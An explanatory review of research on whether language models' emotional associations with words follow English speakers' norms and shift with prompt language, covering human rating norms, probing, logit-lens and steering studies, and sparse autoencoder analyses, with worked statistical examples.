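# Are language models' emotional associations centred on English, and does the language of the prompt change them?

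## What word valence is and how it is measured in people and in models

Valence is the pleasantness of a word or a feeling. English speakers give *sunshine* a high valence, *murder* a low one and *hat* one near the middle. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict the next words in enormous quantities of text, and pick up such associations in the process. Some models are trained mostly on English, and *From Monolingual to Bilingual* (Yuan, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's Llama-3.3 as one of these. People use such models in many languages, which raises the questions of whether a model's emotional associations are stronger in English, whether they follow those of English speakers even in a Dutch or Chinese conversation, and whether they change with the language of the prompt.

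### How people rate words

Psychologists usually measure valence alongside arousal. *Quantifying Valence and Arousal in Text with Multilingual Pre-trained Transformers* (Mendes and Martins, 2023) defines arousal as the degree of excitement that a word provokes, from calm to excited. People rate the two separately because a word can score high on one and low on the other. In *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas* (Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013), for example, Americans rated *librarian* as pleasant but among the least exciting of nearly 14,000 words. Still, very pleasant and very unpleasant words tend to be more arousing than neutral ones, so a plot of arousal against valence is roughly U-shaped.

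Affective norms are average ratings of words, collected from speakers of one language. Psychologists use them to choose words for experiments, and programmers use them to train software that judges the sentiment of a text (Plisiecki and Sobieszek, *Extrapolation of affective norms using transformer-based neural networks*, 2023). The classic set is Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW), which Bradley and Lang published in 1999 and which covers 1,034 words. Raters scored each word on nine-point scales for valence, arousal and dominance (how far the word makes the reader feel in control). Each scale was a row of cartoon figures, and the one for valence ran from a smiling figure to a frowning one. Bradley and Lang's *Measuring emotion* (1994) presents this tool, the Self-Assessment Manikin, as a non-verbal method that needs only three simple judgements.

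ANEW's thousand or so words are too few for many purposes, so Warriner and colleagues set out to cover most of the well-known nouns, verbs and adjectives of English. They recruited US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each participant 75 cents to rate a list of about 350 words on a single dimension. They asked raters to work quickly and go by their first reaction. Each list began with ten ANEW words, ranging from *jail* to *free* for valence, to give raters a sense of the whole range. More than 87 per cent of the words received between 18 and 30 ratings on each dimension, and the published norm for each word is its mean rating.

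The method is noisy. In 9 per cent of the completed lists, the ratings ran opposite to everyone else's, with words like *jail* rated as very happy. The researchers concluded that these raters had read the scale backwards, so they reversed those ratings. A standard check on the remaining noise is to split the raters into two halves and correlate their average ratings; a correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of averages rise and fall together exactly. Warriner and colleagues obtained 0.91 for valence but only 0.69 for arousal. People agree much more on what is pleasant than on what is exciting, which is one reason to concentrate on valence when comparing languages.

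*Valence and arousal ratings for 11,310 simplified Chinese words* (Xu, Li and Chen, 2021) is the largest of these sets for Chinese. Native Mandarin speakers rated valence from −3 to +3 and arousal from 0 to 4. The valence scale used plus and minus signs partly to keep raters from reading it backwards. Raters could answer "N" for a word they did not know, and the researchers excluded anyone who did so for 15 per cent or more of the list. The valence norms come from 1,232 raters, and split-half reliability is 0.97 for valence and 0.85 for arousal.

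English and Chinese speakers rate some words differently. *Vacation* ranks first for valence among the English words, while its Chinese translation ranks 669th in the Chinese list. *Hug* ranks 7th in English and 1,217th in Chinese. The highest-ranked Chinese entry is a four-character phrase meaning that the country prospers and the people are at peace. These ranks exaggerate the difference, however. Chinese speakers still rated their word for *vacation* positively, with an average of 1.58 on a scale that stops at 3, and 669th out of 11,310 is within the top 6 per cent.

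To merge 34 sets of ratings in 13 languages, Mendes and Martins put them all on a range from 0 to 1 by subtracting each scale's lowest value and dividing by the scale's length. *Vacation* then scores (8.53 − 1) / 8 = 0.94 in English and (1.58 + 3) / 6 = 0.76 in Chinese. These scores are comparable only if people use the ends of both scales in the same way, which may not be true. Correlation doesn't depend on the units, so it avoids part of this problem.

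Speakers of different languages mostly agree in their valence ratings. The English ratings of Warriner and colleagues correlate at 0.95 with the English ratings in ANEW and at 0.85 with Dutch speakers' ratings of some 3,700 matching Dutch words. A model that gave each Dutch word the rating English speakers gave its translation would therefore correlate well with the Dutch ratings, so a high correlation is weak evidence that a model has learned anything from Dutch speakers.

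### Asking a model, or reading its hidden states

The simplest way to measure valence in a model is to ask it to rate a word, as a human rater would, with a number or a label. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, asked whether a word had a positive or a negative connotation, and compared the reply with a label derived from ANEW. This method works on any model, including those whose developers keep the internals private. But the result depends on the model's ability to follow the instruction as well as on its associations. Yuan and colleagues accepted only exact matches, so the answer "joyful" got no credit when the label was "positive".

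The other way is to look at the computation that produces the answer. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the output of the layer below. At every layer, the model represents each piece of its input as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. This list is called the hidden state, which *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) describes as a pattern of activity across thousands of neurons.

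People can't read valence directly from a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of a word from its hidden state. To build a simple probe for valence, they give the model words with known ratings and record the hidden state for each word at a chosen layer. A fitting program then searches for a weight for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum is high for pleasant words and low for unpleasant ones. Finally, the researchers test the weights on words that were not used in the fitting.

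Testing the probe on new words is essential because a probe with thousands of weights, trained on only a few hundred words, can usually fit any labels, even random ones. If it also predicts the valence of new words, the hidden states carry information about valence. Even then, the model may not use this information when it answers a question.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a variant of this method in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*. They first decomposed the hidden states into thousands of sparse autoencoder features, which are separate components that are easier to interpret than the raw numbers. They then tested how well the emotion-related features predict human ratings.

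Results depend on which layer of the model is measured. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) compares one model's internal representations with human ratings of 44,728 English words. The correlation for valence peaks at 0.71, at layer 6, while the correlation for arousal never exceeds 0.23. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that one open model encodes valence in its early layers, while another builds it up gradually through the late ones. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses 17 emotion words from ANEW and finds a statistically significant match with human ratings at 36 of one model's 42 layers and 17 of another's 32. Comparing English with Dutch at a single layer could therefore show a gap that would be absent a few layers higher.

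### Correlation and chance accuracy: an invented example

The table below shows how the scoring works, using invented ratings of five words on a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant). The last two columns give two imaginary models' ratings of the Chinese versions of the words. In this example, both models' ratings of the English versions match the English speakers' ratings exactly.

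| Word | English speakers | Chinese speakers | Model A, Chinese words | Model B, Chinese words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funeral | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| storm | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| table | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| success | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| hug | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, written *r*. For two columns *x* and *y* with means *x̄* and *ȳ*, it is

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

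For Model A and the Chinese speakers, both columns average 5. Subtracting 5 leaves −3, −1, 0, 1, 3 for the model and −3, −1, 0, 3, 1 for the speakers. The products of the pairs are 9, 1, 0, 3 and 3, which sum to 16. The squares in each column sum to 20, so the denominator is √(20 × 20) = 20, and *r* = 16 / 20 = 0.80. Model A's correlation with the English speakers is 1. A value of 0 would mean no linear relation, and −1 would mean a perfect negative linear relation.

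When a model gives labels instead of numbers, researchers report its accuracy, the share of words it labels correctly. In this example, ratings above 5 count as positive and ratings below 5 as negative, which excludes *table* because people rated it exactly 5. Model A labels all four remaining words correctly, while Model B mislabels *funeral* as positive and gets three right.

Whether three out of four is a good score depends on chance accuracy, the score expected from guessing. With two labels and equal numbers of positive and negative words, that is 50 per cent. If 70 per cent of the words were positive, a model could score 70 per cent by always answering "positive", so a good score would have to be higher than that. Luck also matters more in small samples. Someone tossing a coin for each of four words would get at least three right in 5 of the 16 possible outcomes, or about 31 per cent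 of the time. A model that guessed between the two labels would score around 50 per cent on a balanced list, so a score far below that, such as 20 per cent, suggests either that it reversed the labels or that many of its replies were not among the permitted ones.

### Two meanings of "English-centred"

A model's emotional associations can be "centred on English" in how strongly the model encodes them or in their content. Encoding is stronger in English if one can read valence from the model's hidden states or answers more accurately in English than in other languages. The content is English-centred if the model's associations match those of English speakers better than those of the people whose language is in use.

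The content of Model A's associations is entirely English-centred. The model labels the Chinese words as accurately as the English ones, so a study that scored only labels would find no gap between the languages. But it rates *hug* higher than *success*, as the invented English speakers do and the invented Chinese speakers do not. Its ratings have a correlation of 1 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.80 with the Chinese speakers' ratings.

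Model B shows the opposite pattern. Its encoding is much stronger in English, where it is perfect, than in Chinese, where its answers correlate at only 0.46 with the Chinese speakers' ratings. Its Chinese answers are still closer to those ratings than to the English ones, with which they correlate at 0.27. A person writing in Chinese would get erratic judgements from Model B, and steady judgements with a foreign slant from Model A.

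If a model's answers in Chinese agree poorly with English norms, the encoding may be weak, or the model may have learned how Chinese speakers feel about the words. Scoring the same answers against both English and Chinese speakers' ratings helps to distinguish these cases. Strength is still hard to measure, because accuracy depends on which ratings are treated as correct. When Model A is scored against ratings from each language's own speakers, its score drops from 1 in English to 0.80 in Chinese. This looks like weaker encoding, but the whole difference is in content. Testing content requires words that the two groups of speakers rate differently, while strength is safer to test on words they rate alike.

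### What an experiment can vary

An experiment on this question has four settings: the prompt language, in which the researcher writes the instruction; the word language, in which the word is presented; the persona, an identity that the prompt assigns to the model, such as "a native speaker of Dutch"; and the language of the ratings that serve as the answer key. The researcher can choose each setting independently. For example, a researcher could write the instruction in English, present the Dutch word *vogel* ("bird"), tell the model that it is a native speaker of Mandarin, and score the reply against the ratings of Dutch speakers.

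With two languages, the four settings allow 16 combinations, and most studies test a few of them. Yuan and colleagues compared Dutch with Chinese by changing the prompt language, the word language and the persona together, while keeping the English key. A difference between the two conditions could come from any of these changes, or arise because Dutch and Chinese speakers differ from English speakers on different words. Wu and colleagues compared English and Chinese words, each with ratings from speakers of the same language, so the word language and the key changed together. These designs answer different questions, so a large effect of language in one does not contradict a small effect in the other.

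There are three main views of how models judge valence. The first is that they apply English speakers' associations in every language, so a Dutch or Chinese word gets the same valence as its English translation. The second is that models represent valence in a form shared across their languages, and that they agree with English speakers mostly because of associations that speakers of all languages share. The third is that the language of the prompt changes the judgement, so the same model rates the same thing as more pleasant in one language than in another.

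## The view that models apply English speakers' associations in every language

The strict version of this view predicts that a model's judgements stay the same when the prompt switches from English to another language. A weaker version predicts that they may change but will still match English speakers' judgements better than those of people who speak the prompt's language. The best evidence, a comparison of English and Korean, favours the weaker version.

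### Emotion words in English and Korean

*Cross-Cultural Emotion Concept Representation* (Kwon, Houlihan and Phillips, 2025) compared how English speakers, Korean speakers and two language models relate emotions to one another. The study used 57 emotion concepts, including guilt, awe and nostalgia. Participants saw two emotions at a time and rated their similarity from 0 (completely different) to 100 (very similar). They did not rate the words for valence.

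The 57 concepts form 57 × 56 / 2 = 1,596 pairs, too many for one person to rate. Each of the 839 English speakers therefore rated 30 randomly selected pairs, and each of the 369 Korean speakers rated 60. This gave about 16 ratings per pair in English and 14 in Korean, which the researchers averaged. They then gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 the same task in English and in Korean, and averaged ten answers for each pair.

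To compare the results they used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It starts with a table for each group that has one row and one column per emotion, with the average similarity of two emotions in the cell where they meet. Every pair appears twice in such a table, so the next step is to keep one half and write it out as a list. The final step is to correlate the lists of two groups. Here is an invented example with four emotions, and so six pairs:

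| Pair | English speakers | Rank | Korean speakers | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guilt, shame | 90 | 1 | 60 | 2 |
| joy, pride | 70 | 2 | 65 | 1 |
| pride, shame | 20 | 3 | 40 | 3 |
| pride, guilt | 15 | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| joy, guilt | 10 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| joy, shame | 5 | 6 | 25 | 4 |

Kwon and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks instead of raw ratings. With *n* pairs, no ties, and a difference *d* between the two ranks of each pair, it is

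*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

The squared differences in the table sum to 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 8, so *ρ* = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77. Ranks are useful because one group may avoid the ends of the scale, as the invented Korean speakers do, without ordering the pairs differently. The method tests whether *sadness* and its Korean counterpart have similar relations to the other 56 words, so the two don't have to mean exactly the same thing.

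The real English and Korean ratings correlate at 0.72. Squaring this gives 0.52, so Kwon and colleagues describe 48 per cent of the variance as unshared. In both languages the main division is between positive and negative emotions. The table below shows the models' results, with weights in the last two columns from a regression explained below.

| Model and prompt language | Correlation with English speakers | Correlation with Korean speakers | English weight | Korean weight |
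|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.908 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o, Korean | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.697 | 0.366 |
| Claude 3.5, English | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.960 | 0.116 |
| Claude 3.5, Korean | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.680 | 0.438 |

When prompted in Korean, both models still gave answers closer to those of English speakers than to those of Korean speakers. Their Korean answers were also very close to their own English answers, with correlations of 0.90 for GPT-4o and 0.93 for Claude 3.5. This is much like the imaginary Model A. The correlation of 0.75 with Korean speakers is only slightly higher than the 0.72 between English and Korean speakers.

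Because the two groups of speakers agree on so much, the correlations alone can't separate their influence. The regression does this by predicting a model's rating of each pair from both human ratings at once:

model's rating = *a* + *b*₁ × English speakers' rating + *b*₂ × Korean speakers' rating

The English weight, *b*₁, is how much the model's rating rises with the English speakers' rating when the Korean speakers' rating stays the same. The Korean weight, *b*₂, is defined the same way with the two languages swapped. Switching the prompt from English to Korean raised GPT-4o's Korean weight from 0.135 to 0.366 and lowered its English weight from 0.908 to 0.697. Claude 3.5's Korean weight rose more, from 0.116 to 0.438. The language of the prompt did make a difference, so the strict version of the view is wrong about these models. But even with Korean prompts, the English weight was nearly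 twice the Korean weight for GPT-4o and about one and a half times the Korean weight for Claude 3.5.

### Could the ratings themselves produce the English lead?

Noise in the human ratings might account for part of the lead. If the Korean averages are noisier than the English ones, any model will correlate less with them, even one that has learned Korean speakers' associations perfectly. The usual formula for this effect is

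observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

A split-half correlation estimates reliability. Kwon and colleagues report no reliability for either language, but their correlations set lower limits on it. Except by chance, a set of ratings can't correlate with anything at more than the square root of its own reliability. Claude's correlation of 0.93 therefore implies a reliability of at least 0.93² = 0.86 for the English ratings. The highest correlation for the Korean ratings is 0.77, which implies only that their reliability is at least 0.59.

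Suppose the English reliability is 0.90 and the models' averages contain no noise. The corrected correlation between GPT-4o's Korean answers and the English speakers' would then be 0.88 / √0.90 = 0.93. If the Korean reliability were 0.65, the corrected correlation with Korean speakers would also be 0.75 / √0.65 = 0.93, and there would be no English lead.

Reliability that low is possible, since the reliability of the arousal ratings in the large English norms was only 0.69. But the two groups in this study gave similar numbers of ratings per pair, so a single Korean rating would have to be only about a third as reliable as a single English one. The two groups would also be nearly identical, with a corrected correlation of 0.94, so there would be few specifically Korean patterns for the models to miss.

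Some of the Korean results look like noise. Korean speakers rated unlike pairs, such as envy and relaxedness, boredom and horror, or happiness and regret, as moderately similar, while they rated guilt and shame as less similar than English speakers did. Careless answers can produce this pattern because they pull all averages towards the middle of the scale. Kwon and colleagues interpret it as a real difference, in which emotions are more strongly connected throughout the Korean network, and they may be right. A split-half check of the Korean ratings would help decide between these explanations.

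The regression has the same weakness. Noise in the Korean ratings shrinks the Korean weight and shifts some of it to the English weight, because the two sets of ratings are correlated. The change between prompts is more reliable evidence, since the results for both prompts were compared with the same Korean ratings, which contain the same noise. The English lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

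Another concern is that the list of emotions began in English. The researchers took concepts that psychologists often study, and 25 bilingual translators independently translated them into Korean. On average they agreed on 66.5 per cent of the translations, and four more bilingual experts settled the final list. Loose translations would lower the correlation between the two human groups, but they don't easily explain the models' answers. If a model followed the meaning of a loosely translated Korean word, its answers should become less like English speakers' answers, yet the models' answers in Korean still correlated with English speakers' at 0.88.

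The choice of concepts matters more, because a list that starts in English leaves out emotions that have a name only in Korean. *EVOKE* (2026), a dataset of 1,427 Korean and 1,399 English emotion words, identifies words specific to each language and links the others through many-to-many translations. Words found only in Korean would be a good test of what the models have learned from Korean, because English speakers have no ready-made associations with them. Kwon and colleagues plan to add some of these words.

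Also, the ratings are of how similar two emotions are, which depends on more than valence. A model could appear closer to English speakers in this analysis because it matches them on whether guilt resembles shame, even if it matches Korean speakers on how pleasant every emotion is. The study is therefore strong evidence of English-centred content in how models relate emotions, but only indirect evidence about valence.

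### Newer models and other languages

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. No direct replication seems to have appeared, either with 2026 models or in a language other than Korean. Suitable human data are becoming easier to find. For example, *Investigating the structure of emotions by analyzing similarity and association* (2026) has released 240 people's judgements of how similar 48 emotion words are.

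*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest recent test. It builds on a survey of 598 European Americans and Latin Americans, who rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Some of these emotions, such as friendly feelings, connect people ("engaging"), while others, such as pride, set the individual apart ("disengaging"). Latin Americans said they would express the engaging emotions more strongly than the disengaging ones, and European Americans said the reverse.

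The researchers gave the survey to six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 32B, and told each model which group it belonged to. All six expressed engaging emotions more strongly in both roles. This was wrong for European Americans, even though the models should have English-speaking Americans' associations if this view is right. A model can therefore be insensitive to culture without matching English speakers. Its pattern may not match any group of people, perhaps because developers train chatbots to be friendly.

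Another result from the same study is easier to reconcile with an English bias. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues translated the Latin American prompts from Spanish into English, all six models came closer to the human findings. On a scale from −9 to +9, Gemini rose from 2 to 6 and GPT-4o mini from 3 to 6, while Mistral and Qwen gained one point each. This is a difference in strength, in the sense used earlier, because the English prompts improved the models' match with people who are not English speakers.

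Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *CULEMO*, found something similar with older models. They wrote 400 questions about how a person would feel in a situation, and had at least five native speakers from each of six countries answer them. They then asked models the questions in English, with a sentence naming the country, and in the local language. GPT-4 matched Ethiopian answers 54 per cent of the time in English and 29 per cent in Amharic. For Germany and Mexico, its scores in the two languages were within a point of each other, so the advantage of English depended heavily on how well the model handled the local language.

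Their examples also show GPT-4 giving the same answer for every country. Asked about parents who arrange a marriage without the person's input, it answered "anger" for all six. Annotators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates also chose "anger", while those in Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico chose "neutral". This fits the English-centred view, but GPT-4 also answered "anger" for all six countries when asked about someone insulting a person's religion, for which the American annotators had chosen "neutral".

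*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) provides evidence against the strict version of this view. Models rated how ideal high-energy pleasant states were, and the average rating was 4.52 with English prompts and 4.12 with Chinese ones. If models applied the same associations in every language, the two averages should have been about the same.

### Embeddings of emotion words in 2023

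The idea that multilingual models are English-centred about emotion is older than these chatbots. Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, tested this idea on XLM-RoBERTa, a model that turns text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the text's meaning. They compared it with four RoBERTa models, one each for English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, trained only on text in that language.

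The embeddings of two separately trained models are not directly comparable, because the same position in each list of numbers can stand for unrelated things. Havaldar and colleagues therefore compared distances. For *joy*, they measured the distance from its embedding to those of other emotions in each model, then correlated the two sets of distances. In their illustration, the four distances are 13.05, 9.85, 12.55 and 2.23 in the English model and 28.44, 6.68, 28.48 and 4.25 in the multilingual one, which gives a correlation of 0.83. In the full study, they repeated this for 271 emotions and averaged the correlations. The method follows the logic of representational similarity analysis, but uses distances inside a model in place of human ratings.

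The average correlation between English and Spanish was 0.222 when each language had its own model and 0.628 within the multilingual model. The correlation with English rose from 0.213 to 0.437 for Chinese and from 0.055 to 0.485 for Japanese. Havaldar and colleagues concluded that multilingual training anchors other languages' emotion words to English.

The rise is weaker evidence for this view than it appears. The low figures come from comparing separate models, which differ in their training texts and makers as well as their language. Two Spanish models from different makers might also have correlated poorly, but the study didn't include such a pair. The high figures come from a single model, trained on texts such as Wikipedia articles about the same topics in many languages. This shared training should bring translations close together, which would make their distances to other words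 similar too. The correlation would rise in the same way if the English words had moved towards the Spanish ones.

Comparing each language's own model with the multilingual one gives better evidence about the direction. The correlation was 0.758 for English and between 0.318 and 0.378 for the other three languages, so English emotion words changed much less in the multilingual model than the others did. Anchoring to English would produce this pattern, but it could also mean that the smaller languages' own models were poor and the multilingual model improved on them. Only a comparison with human ratings could distinguish these explanations, and the embedding experiment didn't include one.

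Smaller problems are that the non-English phrases were machine translations and that the 271 English emotions became only 210 different ones in Chinese. Also, when the researchers replaced straight-line distance with a measure based on the angle between embeddings, the figures for separate models became negative (−0.219 for Spanish and −0.223 for Chinese). These are so close in size to the original figures that the sign may have been reversed. The increase within the multilingual model appears either way, and also with Spearman's correlation, where Spanish rises from 0.248 to 0.567.

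Havaldar and colleagues also put 19 questions to the chatbots GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two volunteers per language rated how closely each answer matched what they would expect from a native speaker. For Chinese and Japanese, the answers were rated lower when the models were prompted in that language than when they were prompted in English with a sentence such as "You live in Japan". When asked in English about confronting a friend in the friend's home, GPT-4 answered that it would feel nervous and anxious, but its answer to the Japanese version described a "fun and exciting experience". Eight volunteers are too few to establish much, but later and larger studies, including those of Belay and colleagues and Bhattacharyya and colleagues, have also found that models do better with English prompts.

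### Do models process other languages through English?

Supporters of the view can point to a possible mechanism, in which a model converts Korean input into something close to English in its middle layers, works on it there, and converts the result back into Korean. English associations could then shape the answer even though no English is visible.

Most of the evidence comes from a technique called the logit lens. At its last layer, a model multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix *U* that has one row for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

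*p* = softmax(*Uh*)

The logit lens applies this step to the hidden states of earlier layers, which gives the word the model would produce if processing stopped there.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Meta's Llama-2 models, which were trained mostly on English text. In one task, the prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then gave *fleur* ("flower") for the model to translate. On tasks of this kind, the logit lens showed no meaningful word up to about layer 40 of the largest model's 80 layers. From layer 41 to layer 70, the most likely word was the English one, here *flower*, even though the task involved no English. The Chinese word became the most likely only in the last ten layers.

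Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model's middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much more English. They did not conclude that the model translates into English. The hidden states in these layers have little in common with the directions that stand for output words in any language, and the logit lens does not detect most of their content.

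Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the work to whole sentences. They had four models write in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether an English equivalent of each word had appeared in the hidden states as the model produced it. In Mandarin, an English equivalent had appeared for 71 per cent of the words in Gemma-2-27B, 69 per cent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B. Aya had the most multilingual training of the four and Gemma the least. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya they rarely appeared for grammatical words such as prepositions.

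Schut and colleagues then steered models towards chosen topics. They subtracted the average hidden state for contrasting sentences from the average for sentences on the topic, and added the difference, called a steering direction, to the hidden state while the model wrote. Directions computed from English sentences generally steered French or Mandarin output better than directions computed from sentences in the output language itself. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens because steering changes what the model does. The model may rely on English concepts, or English sentences may simply give a cleaner estimate of a concept that all the languages share. Steering directions for the same topic were similar across languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), which fits the second explanation.

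Other results suggest that the middle layers follow whatever language dominates the training. The literature review in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) describes two models with heavy Japanese training, Swallow and LLM-jp, that default to Japanese. It also cites evidence of language-independent concepts in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is from the same family as one of the models that showed an English lead in the Korean study. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) likewise describes a shared space followed by language-specific decoding. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) reports that GPT and Gemini models answered factual questions better in the original language than in English translation, and concludes that models rely on the input language for internal processing as well as for the answer.

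The most serious challenge is to the logit lens itself. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same hidden states in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The first was the logit lens. The second was the tuned lens, which first adjusts each layer's hidden state to resemble the final layer's. The third learns which region each language's hidden states occupy and checks which region a new hidden state falls into, without using output words.

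On exam questions in languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the other two methods did. The gap was especially large for models with middling multilingual ability. In Llama-3.1, for example, the logit lens pointed strongly to English, while the regional method favoured the language of the question. Both methods found little English in Apertus, the most multilingual model tested.

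None of the three methods is neutral. The tuned lens learns to predict the final output, so it may hide a real English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues had avoided it. The regional method learns from examples of each input language, so it is naturally sensitive to that language. Bayazit and colleagues note that there is no independent record of a model's "internal language" to check the methods against. English concepts may well have a privileged place in models trained mostly on English, as the steering results suggest, but the logit lens percentages shouldn't be taken as the share of a model's thinking that is in English.

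Almost none of this work tested emotional words. Wendler and colleagues used words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, mostly nouns, and suggested emotional differences between languages as a subject for future research. The list used by Schut and colleagues included *happy*, *good*, *bad* and *beautiful*, but they gave no separate results for these words. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, studied emotion in hidden states using datasets in five languages and reported a universal emotional subspace. This finding fits better with the view that languages share their representation of valence. The results of Wu and colleagues also fit better with that view, because they could predict Chinese ratings with a method fitted on English words.

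Even if emotional words passed through an English stage in the middle layers, this would not show that models apply English speakers' associations to them. If the Chinese word for *hug* passed through a state that the logit lens decodes as "hug", that state could still carry information about how Chinese speakers use the word. *Hug* ranks much higher for valence in English speakers' norms than in Chinese speakers' norms. With enough words like this, researchers could test whether the middle-layer states for the Chinese words predict the English ratings better than the Chinese ones.

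## The view that valence is represented in a form shared across languages

On this view, a model has one internal scale of pleasantness for words in every language. *Sunshine* and its Chinese translation would shift the hidden state in one direction, and *murder* and its translation would shift it in the opposite direction. There is good reason to expect this, because a model has limited capacity, and one scale uses less of it than a separate scale for each of fifty languages. Speakers of different languages also agree on how pleasant most words are, so a model loses little by treating translations alike.

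Researchers can test this view with probes, without asking the model for any judgements. If languages share a representation of valence, a probe fitted to English words should also predict the valence of Chinese words, and vice versa. If that representation is centred on English, probes fitted to English words should transfer better than probes fitted to words in other languages.

Earlier work on simpler models made the idea plausible. In 2021 Autumn Toney and Aylin Caliskan introduced ValNorm, a method that scores a word's valence by how much closer its embedding is to those of pleasant words than to those of unpleasant ones. They applied it to static embeddings, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context, and found consistent valence associations in seven languages, including Chinese, Polish and Turkish. But each language had its own embeddings, so the result shows that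 texts in these languages contain similar associations. A model trained on all of them could still learn the associations separately for each language.

### How sparse autoencoders work

Wu and colleagues looked for a shared scale in sparse autoencoder features. The raw numbers in a hidden state are hard to interpret because a single one may respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rewrite each hidden state *h* as a sum of components:

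*h* ≈ *z*₁*f*₁ + *z*₂*f*₂ + … + *z*_L*f*_L

Each *f* is a feature, a fixed list of numbers as long as the hidden state itself. Each *z* is the feature's activation, which is zero when the feature is absent and larger the more strongly it is present. The network computes the activations in one step,

*z* = *δ*(*Wh* + *b*)

where *W* and *b* are weights learned in training and the function *δ* turns small and negative values into zero. There are many more features than numbers in the hidden state, but training pushes the network to use only a few at a time. That is why it is called sparse.

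In an invented example, a hidden state has only two numbers, and there are three features: "unpleasant" (1, 0), "water" (0, 1) and "sport" (−1, 1). The hidden state for *flood*, (2, 3), is 2 × unpleasant + 3 × water, and the one for *swimming*, (−2, 5), is 2 × sport + 3 × water. The raw numbers for the two words are quite different, but both hidden states contain the water feature to the same degree. Researchers name features afterwards, by looking at the texts that activate them.

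### Predicting English and Chinese ratings

Wu and colleagues used publicly available autoencoders for two models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3 8B, at layers roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each model. For each of the names of 26 emotions in English and Chinese, they took words that people associate with the name and kept up to ten whose features were most similar to the name's. They defined the English "emotion space" as all the features active for any of the English words, and built the Chinese one the same way.

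These spaces are large. At layer 9 of Gemma, the English space contains about half of all the features in the autoencoder, so many of its features probably have little to do with emotion. Two sets this large would overlap somewhat even if they were unrelated. The last column of the table below gives the overlap expected in that case. It is the English count times the Chinese count, divided by the total number of features (16,384 for Gemma and 32,768 for Llama).

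| Model and layer | English emotion space | Chinese emotion space | Features in both | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 9 | 8,249 | 7,947 | 5,662 | 4,001 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | 4,595 | 3,789 | 2,899 | 1,063 |
| Gemma, layer 31 | 2,437 | 1,252 | 754 | 186 |
| Llama, layer 7 | 10,573 | 11,723 | 7,860 | 3,783 |
| Llama, layer 15 | 7,796 | 9,628 | 5,089 | 2,291 |
| Llama, layer 23 | 3,790 | 4,799 | 1,765 | 555 |

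The overlap is well above chance everywhere but far from complete, especially in the later layers. At layer 31 of Gemma, fewer than a third of the English emotion features also belong to the Chinese space.

The main experiment tested whether the features predict human ratings. Wu and colleagues recorded the feature activations for the 13,915 words in the large English norms and the 11,310 words in the Chinese ones. They then used LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees, to predict each word's rating from its activations. They fitted the program on four fifths of the words and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every word had been tested. They gave the program either all the features, only those common to both emotion spaces, or only those in neither space.

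The common features predicted the ratings about as well as all the features together, and significantly better than the features in neither space. Valence was easier to predict than arousal. The number of features doesn't explain the common features' advantage, because at layer 31 of Gemma the autoencoder has only 754 of them, compared with about 13,400 features in neither space. Wu and colleagues report the same pattern across layers.

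However, the common features' advantage might come from how often they are active. A feature gets into the common set by responding to at least one of a few hundred English words and at least one of a few hundred Chinese words, so this set favours features that respond to many words of any kind. A feature outside both spaces responded to none of those words. Many such features may hardly ever respond to single words, and a feature that is almost always zero can't help predict anything. A fairer comparison would use unrelated features that are active equally often. Another check would be to use the same sets to predict a property with no emotional content, such as word length. If the common features were better at that too, their advantage would have little to do with emotion.

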